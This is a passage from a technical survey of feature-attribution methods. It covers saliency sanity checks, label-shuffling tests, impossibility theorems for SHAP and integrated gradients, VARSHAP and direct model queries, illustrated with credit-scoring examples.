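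The two sets of absolute scores have a rank correlation of 0.7 and a cosine similarity of 0.93. The absolute weights alone have a rank correlation of 0.1. Ranking the columns by the size of their values, without any model, gives a correlation of 0.9 with either set of absolute scores. The signed scores have a correlation of −0.4.

All of these scores are correct. Savings add 1.6 points in the trained model and subtract 4 in the random one, and integrated gradients from the column means and marginal SHAP would give the same numbers. But someone who sees savings at the top of the list can't conclude that the model learned to give savings a large weight.

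Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, recommend computing an attribution both with and without multiplying by the input. On photographs, integrated gradients without the multiplication looked random once the researchers had randomised three layers, and SSIM was about half as high as with the multiplication. However, the version without multiplication measures an average slope rather than a contribution.

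*BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of tabular models, rescales each column by its quantiles so that outliers have less influence on its measures. The rescaling has to happen before training, so it changes the model as well as the explanation.

Guided backpropagation can produce attributions that resemble the input without multiplying by it. A ReLU unit is on only when its weighted sum is positive, so the units that are on tend to have positive weights for large positive inputs and negative weights for large negative ones. Guided backpropagation adds up these units' weights using only positive multipliers, so the sum resembles the input even if all the weights are random. The plain gradient uses both positive and negative multipliers, which mostly cancel this resemblance.

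*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proves a version of this for layers whose units have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, and finds that random networks nearly meet that condition. For the applicant above, guided backpropagation through a wide random network could return attributions close to the row's own values, with savings getting by far the largest.

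### Tasks on which both methods pass

Similar maps from trained and random networks don't always mean that a saliency method has failed. A digit image contains nothing but a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that Adebayo and colleagues' results depend partly on their choice of tasks.

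Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The random network's maps marked both photographs, while the trained network's marked only the relevant one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, which they call vanilla backpropagation, both passed.

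The credit example shows the same dependence on the task. Suppose savings have no effect on the outcome, so their trained weight is 0 instead of 0.2. The rank correlation between the trained network's absolute scores and those of the same random network then falls from 0.7 to −0.3. Gradient × input now appears to pass, although neither the method nor the applicant has changed.

Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but the check is more convincing here because the correct object is known. Their results show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but don't make it useful on ordinary photographs, where a map that looks the same for a random network is still no evidence of what the trained network learned.

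### Passing the tests with wrong scores

A method that passes the weight test depends on the weights, and one that passes the label test depends on what the model learned from the labels. Neither result shows that the scores are correct. For example, a program that computed correct gradients but swapped the names of the income and debt columns would pass both tests. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

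In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), the gradients of image classifiers before and after training were uncorrelated, so the plain gradient easily passed the random-weights test. Yet on images made of a digit and an uninformative block, the trained networks' gradients still gave some of their highest scores to the block.

A small change to a saliency method can also be enough to pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares each pixel's scores across classes to decide which pixels to keep. A pixel has the same value whichever class we explain, so with gradient × input this comparison depends only on the gradients. The resulting maps pass the tests even though they don't look very different from existing ones.

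### Text, weather and brain signals

In text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found much less influence from the input. When they randomised the layers of a BERT network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the median cosine similarity between integrated gradients before and after randomisation was close to zero, with or without multiplication by the input. They suggest that positive and negative products cancel when the method adds up the hundreds of numbers in a token's embedding. A numeric column in a table has only one product, so nothing cancels, and tables should behave more like images in this respect.

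In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues tested integrated gradients and gradient × input on a weather-forecasting network in October 2026. They made five versions of the network with random weights. They then compared the trained network's attributions with those of the random networks, the random networks' attributions with each other, and both sets with the input. They avoided rank correlation for the maps because so many scores were close to zero.

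For both methods, the random networks' attributions resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's. The maps had almost no correlation with the input values, but the rankings of weather variables partly followed their size. In a removal test, the attributions predicted the effect of removing a variable better than its size did, which suggests that size doesn't fully explain the rankings.

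In *Beyond Reconstruction* (November 2026), Lam, Nguyen and colleagues studied networks that remove eye movements and other interference from recordings of brain activity. They scored the reliability of each network's explanations using stability, removal tests and how well the explanations matched the interference. When they randomised the weights of one network, the quality of its output collapsed, but its reliability score rose slightly. They conclude that the score is meaningful only if the network successfully removes interference.

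The quantity they explained may account for the rise. It was the total energy of the signal that the network removed:

g(y) = Σ (yₜ − f(y)ₜ)²

Here yₜ is the recording at time t and f(y) is the cleaned version. If a random network's output is close to zero, it removes almost everything, so the explained quantity g is roughly Σ yₜ². The gradient is then roughly 2yₜ, twice the recording itself. Strong interference produces large values in the recording, so the gradient would match the interference well even though the network had learned nothing. Even a plain gradient can follow the input if the explained quantity contains the input.

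Such tests remain uncommon outside images. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares the evaluation measures in three software packages, of which only Quantus includes the weight test. No such tests for ordinary tables seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest is the schizophrenia study, which trained networks on shuffled diagnoses but used them to set a threshold for averaged scores, not to test whether individual people's attributions changed.

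### A label-shuffling test for a table

Shuffling labels suits tables better than randomising weights because it also works for boosted trees, which have no layers of weights to replace. It leaves the columns' values and correlations intact and breaks only their connection with the outcome. An analyst could run the test as follows:

1. Train several models on the real labels, changing only the random seed.
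2. Shuffle the labels among the training rows and train again with the same settings, repeating any step that uses the labels, such as feature selection. Do this at least 20 times, and check that these models do no better than chance on new rows.
3. Compute attributions for the same test rows under every model, with the same method and baseline. Always explain the same output, such as the log-odds of default, even when two models predict different classes.
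4. In each row, leave out columns that must score zero, and rank the others from the most positive score to the most negative. Compute the rank correlation between each real-label model and each shuffled-label model, and average over rows.
5. Do the same for pairs of real-label models.

If the average correlation between attribution rankings is 0.8 between real-label models but 0.05 between real-label and shuffled-label models, the attributions depend on what the models learned from the labels. If both correlations are 0.8, the rankings reflect the input or the method more than the labels. If both are near zero, the attributions vary so much between training runs that the test can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the random seed.

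Magnitudes are a poor basis for this comparison. A model that learns little from shuffled labels will have small scores in every column, so the magnitudes will change even if the order still follows the input. If the model uses none of the columns, all its scores will be zero, leaving no order to compare. The analyst then needs to train both kinds of model for longer or with weaker penalties on complexity.

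One shuffle isn't enough, because a column with an extreme value can land at either end of a signed ranking, depending on the sign of its random weight. In the credit example, the signed correlation was −0.4 when savings had a random weight of −0.5, but it would have been 0.6 with a weight of +0.5.

Results from shuffled labels can also vary widely for other reasons. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled diagnoses to test classification accuracy instead of attributions. When the task was to distinguish two kinds of dementia, the real labels gave an AUC of 0.67 and the shuffled labels averaged 0.52, but about one shuffle in ten did at least as well as the real labels.

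## Predicting what happens when a feature changes: a theorem and five small tables

Even when an attribution depends on the trained model, it may not support the predictions people make from it. A declined applicant who sees a negative score for income may conclude that a higher income would help. A developer who sees a score near zero for postcode may conclude that the model ignores postcodes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, using integrated gradients or SHAP to draw either kind of conclusion isn't guaranteed to be more reliable than guessing.

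### Recourse and spurious features

The applicant asks whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, which Bilodeau and colleagues call the recourse task. The developer asks whether the output varies with the feature at all, which is their spurious-feature task. Both tasks concern the model's behaviour near one input, where the feature moves by at most some distance δ from its current value.

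We can treat each question as a statistical test. In the spurious-feature task, the null hypothesis is that the output is flat within δ of the input, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. The user looks at the attribution and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects at random 30 per cent of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Random guessing always gives a total of 1, so a useful test needs a higher total.

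The theorem applies to methods with two properties, completeness and a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

then each feature's score must equal the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Adding a separate term for age, for example, must not change the score for income. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

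For any such method, and any test that uses only its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity and sensitivity are worst-case values over all the models that each hypothesis allows. The theorem also requires a model class that can represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

### The proof with one feature

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, which must be f(x) − f(x′). Let the input be 5 and the baseline 0. The five models below follow straight lines between the listed points:

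| Model | f(0) | f(4) | f(5) | f(6) | Near the input | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | rises | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | rises | −5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | rises | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | falls | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | flat | 5 |

Models 1, 2 and 3 are identical between 4 and 6, but their attributions are 5, −5 and 0. Changing the model between 0 and 4 can produce any other attribution too. Models 1, 4 and 5 all have an attribution of 5, although one rises near the input, one falls and one is flat.

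Suppose a user who sees a score of 5 rejects flatness 80 per cent of the time. The user is then right about model 1 with probability 0.8 and about model 5 with probability 0.2. These probabilities sum to 1 whatever the rejection rate, so the smaller one is at most 0.5. Since we can build a similar pair of models for every possible score, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a probability of being right above 0.5.

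The argument extends to whole tables by linearity. We can draw a separate curve for each column and add the curves, so every column can have any score together with any behaviour near the input. The same works for SHAP, as long as some background rows lie outside the neighbourhood, where we are free to change the model.

A baseline inside the neighbourhood avoids this problem. In the loan model, comparing applicant B with someone who has the same income but a debt of 1 gives B's debt a score of −3, and reducing B's debt to 1 would raise the prediction by exactly 3. When the baseline differs from the input in only one feature, a complete attribution is the difference between the two predictions.

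### Ten networks for each table

Networks trained on real data may not bend in these ways. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five small tables, covering wine, credit, chess, *E. coli* bacteria and abalone (a shellfish). They trained ten networks on each table, computed attributions for 20 examples, and compared what the scores implied with how the networks behaved.

They examined sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy, because accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. SHAP and integrated gradients mostly performed close to chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The theorem doesn't cover those three, because they are not complete.

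SHAP and integrated gradients may have done poorly in the recourse task for a simpler reason than distant bends. The test counted a positive score as a prediction that the output rises with the feature. But integrated gradients used the column means as the baseline, so even in a linear model the score has the same sign as the coefficient only when the feature's value is above its mean. If a column is spread evenly around its mean, the test's rule is wrong half of the time. The same applies to SHAP when the features are independent.

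Anyone who knows the baseline can correct for this by dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline value. B's income had an attribution of −3.5 against the average applicant, whose income was one unit higher, so the corrected value is 3.5. This is the average slope for income along the path, and its positive sign correctly shows that a higher income would raise B's score. The experiment doesn't show how well corrected attributions would have done. The theorem would still apply to them, since model 2 in the table has an average slope of −1 between baseline and input but a slope of 1 at the input.

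The spurious-feature task avoids the problem with signs, so near-chance results on it are better evidence against the scores. But a correct contribution can still be near zero just because the feature is close to its baseline, as on Koenen and Wright's simulated tables.

### Small changes and large ones

If the slope at the input isn't zero, the plain gradient must give the right direction for a small enough change, because a derivative describes what happens as the change shrinks to nothing. How small the change must be depends on how quickly the slope itself can vary. Suppose the slope g is positive and can change by at most β per unit. Raising the feature by δ then raises the output by at least

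g·δ − β·δ²/2

which is positive whenever δ is less than 2g/β. With a slope of 1 and a β of 0.5, the direction is safe for any increase below 4 units. With a β of 50, it is safe only below 0.04.

Without a limit on β, no particular distance is safe. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that the gradient succeeds in a small enough neighbourhood but can fail in a larger one. In the loan model, A's zero gradient for debt is a good guide to the effect of one extra unit of debt, but three extra units would cut A's score from 6 to 3.

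SmoothGrad and LIME use the model's behaviour over a region around the input, so they should be most helpful for predicting the effects of changes about as large as their perturbations. This may explain why they did well on some of the tables, where the questions were about local behaviour. These tasks, like Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' benchmark, suit methods that measure sensitivity.

### Ordinary models and ordinary users

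The theorem describes a worst case, which may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case. They proved that, for a simple family of polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

A made-up family of curves shows how this can happen without anyone choosing models to cause trouble. Let x be a standard normal feature and let

f(x) = a·x + b·x²

where a and b are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The SHAP score is a·x + b·(x² − 1), and the slope is a + 2·b·x. For a person two standard deviations above average, the two have opposite signs for 11 per cent of such curves. At one standard deviation the figure is 35 per cent. For a person with exactly the average value, the SHAP score is −b and the slope is a, so one sign gives no information about the other.

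The probability of a wrong sign depends heavily on the input and on how curved the model is. The rate of one quarter comes from one family of functions, so we can't assume it holds for a credit model.

Critics have called earlier examples of misleading SHAP scores artificial. In response, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers have unsatisfactory SHAP scores, and that regression models have similar problems. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a model.

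A second objection is that these methods were built for another purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to divide up the difference between two outputs. The score of 5 is correct for models 1, 4 and 5, because the output of each rises by 5 between the baseline and the input. The theorem is compatible with these scores being correct, but it shows that a user can't predict from a correct division what a change in the feature would do.

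This objection defends the methods, but not the common practice of reading their scores as advice. The newsletter essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects more broadly to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. Its author accepts many of the criticisms, mostly as guidance for research. Bilodeau and colleagues' criticism is more specific, because it concerns two well-defined questions that users actually ask.

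### What an attribution can rule out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) is the closest follow-up. It extends the negative result to the gradient and identifies assumptions under which explanations do carry information. It starts from a set of models that the user considers possible. The prediction for one input rules out every model that would have predicted something else, and the explanation may then rule out more.

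They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. More exactly, there must be some chance of drawing a random sample of n inputs for which the explanation rules out at least one otherwise possible pattern of predictions.

By this definition, the gradient is informative when the user knows that the model is linear, because the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. It is completely uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, or even any polynomial. The proof reverses the construction in the table above. It changes the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input, which can give the gradient any value without changing the predictions for any of the n sampled inputs.

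This result is consistent with the guarantee for small changes. For each smooth model with a nonzero slope, the gradient gives the right direction within some distance. But a user who knows nothing else about the model doesn't know that distance, and so can't draw a conclusion about any particular change.

The gradient becomes informative again if the user knows limits on both the slope and how fast it can change. Such a limit helps with integrated gradients too. Take the score of 5 from the one-feature table, which means an average slope of 1 over a distance of 5. If the slope can't change by more than 0.3 per unit, then the slope at the input differs from the average by at most

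0.3 · 5 / 2 = 0.75

so it must be at least 0.25. The output therefore rises at the input, which rules out models 4 and 5. The same calculation shows why nearby baselines are safer, since the possible error grows with the distance.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for a wide range of methods. They assume completeness, a stronger form of linearity, and a score of zero for any feature the model never uses. For a smooth model, such a method must return

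(slope at the input) × (input − baseline) + remainder

for each feature. If small changes in the model's outputs can cause only small changes in the scores, the size of the remainder is limited by the model's greatest curvature. On a nearly linear model, all these methods therefore give almost the same answer, and dividing by the distance from the baseline approximately recovers the slope. Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard this as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive, but it is useful to anyone who wants to predict the effect of a change.

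Finding a bound on curvature is difficult in practice. A ReLU network doesn't strictly have one, because its slope jumps at every bend. An analyst would have to bound the size of those jumps or use a smoother network.

Günther and colleagues' results for SHAP concern decision trees. SHAP is uninformative if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, because a deep tree can isolate every sampled input in its own tiny box and give any predictions for those inputs without changing the SHAP scores of the input being explained. This holds even if the model is a sum of one-feature trees. SHAP divides up the predictions of such a model exactly, since each score is the feature's own term minus that term's average, but the scores still don't restrict what the model predicts for other inputs.

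If the user knows a maximum depth K, SHAP becomes informative. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a tree of depth K can have up to 2ᴷ different outputs and the proof considers enough inputs to exhaust them. At depth 20, that means more than a million inputs. Günther and colleagues stress that being informative is necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

Explaining more inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because SHAP and the gradient provably remain uninformative on the same unrestricted classes for any finite number of explained inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' guarantee for discarding features doesn't conflict with this, because it uses an average over the whole distribution of shuffled rows. It also limits only the average change in the output, not the change for each person.

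### VARSHAP: Shapley values from nearby data

Another response is to stop distant data from influencing the scores. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected output with a variance:

Φⱼ = Σ over S of weight(S) · [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)]

The weights are the usual Shapley weights. V(S) is the variance of the output when the features in S stay at the input's values and the others vary randomly around theirs. In the standard version, the noise for feature j is normal with variance α·σⱼ², where σⱼ² is the column's variance and α sets the size of the neighbourhood. A feature counts as important if fixing its value makes the output vary less near the input.

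Gajewski and colleagues simulated two datasets, each with three groups of patients, A, B and C. In the first, everyone's outcome is x₁ + 0.2·x₂. In the second, group C follows the formula x₁ − 0.05·x₁·x₂ instead. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where the model behaves the same way in both cases. SHAP's score for x₂ changed from positive to negative, while the scores from VARSHAP and LIME stayed about the same. The result was similar when they explained the formulas directly, so errors in training the networks didn't cause the change.

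They call SHAP's change a flaw. It would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what a small change in x₂ would do for this patient. But SHAP compares the patient with everyone in the data, and the predictions for group C had changed, so a different score is correct for that comparison.

VARSHAP has its own limitation, which is that it discards direction. For a linear model with independent noise, the score is

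Φⱼ = −wⱼ² · α · σⱼ²

With standardised columns, coefficients of 2 and −1, and α = 0.25, the scores are −1 and −0.25. They would be the same with coefficients of −2 and 1, so VARSHAP can't answer the recourse question. When the noise is small and the model is smooth, the formula also holds approximately with the gradient in place of the coefficients, so VARSHAP ranks standardised features much as the absolute gradient does.

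It is better suited to the spurious-feature question, because a feature the model never uses always scores zero. But the model may still use a feature that scores zero, since fixing a feature can raise or lower the variance, and the two effects can cancel in the average.

Gajewski and colleagues compared VARSHAP with Kernel SHAP and LIME on data about handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease, with three models for each dataset. They ranked eight versions of the methods on 12 measures. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, ahead of 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with background data and 5.51 for the best version of LIME. But Kernel SHAP led on three of the six measures of faithfulness, and LIME led on the other three, which replaced features in a different way. VARSHAP's advantage came from measures of stability and simplicity. None of the 12 measures tested whether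 users could predict the effect of changing a feature.

### Asking the model directly

Someone with access to the model can change the feature and look at the new prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and prove how well it works for the spurious-feature task. The test draws n random values of the feature within δ of its current value and runs the model on each. If the output changes for any of them, the model uses the feature in that range.

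A flat model never triggers a false alarm, so the specificity is exactly 1. The sensitivity depends on how steep the model can be. If its slope never exceeds L and the variation has a size of ε, then

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

Without a limit on the slope, the output could change and change back within an interval too short for random values to hit. With L = 2, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each query has a one-in-ten chance of finding the variation, so 44 queries find it with 99 per cent probability. If the variation were a tenth as large, it would take 459 queries to reach the same probability.

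Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 model evaluations. A gradient needs far fewer, but exact SHAP values for ten features require predictions for 1,024 sets of features, which comes to about 100,000 evaluations with 100 background rows.

Many practical questions need far fewer queries. Applicant B, with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, scores −1 and needs 2 to pass. Trying different values in the loan model shows that B would pass with an income of 1.6 or a debt of 1, and neither number appears in any of B's attributions.

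*Feature Responsiveness Scores* turns queries like these into a score for each feature. It lists the changes a person could realistically make to one feature and reports the share that would lead to approval. If B could raise income to any level up to 3, and all those levels counted equally, the responsiveness of income would be 0.7, because every income from 1.6 upwards passes. If B could reduce debt to any level down to zero, the responsiveness of debt would be 0.5. The method can also include knock-on effects, such as a person getting older as their credit history lengthens.

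In one example from the paper, a boosted-tree model denied someone credit. The four features with the largest SHAP scores were past late payments, credit use, age and number of dependents. No permitted change to any one of them would have led to approval, but changes to monthly income or the number of credit lines could have.

On home-equity credit data, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* reports that 92.7 per cent of LIME explanations and 77.3 per cent of SHAP explanations contained no feature that could lead to approval if changed alone. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because with logistic regression only 41.0 per cent of the people denied could gain approval by changing a single feature. The figures also combine two problems, features that have too little effect on the prediction and features that people can't change as needed. Age, for example, can strongly affect a prediction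 even though nobody can reduce it.

Direct queries also have limits. Changing one feature at a time misses effects that appear only when two change together, and testing every pair takes many more predictions. Changing features can also create off-distribution rows. Most importantly, direct queries require access to the model, so a lender can run them before writing to a declined applicant, but an applicant who receives only a list of attributions can't.
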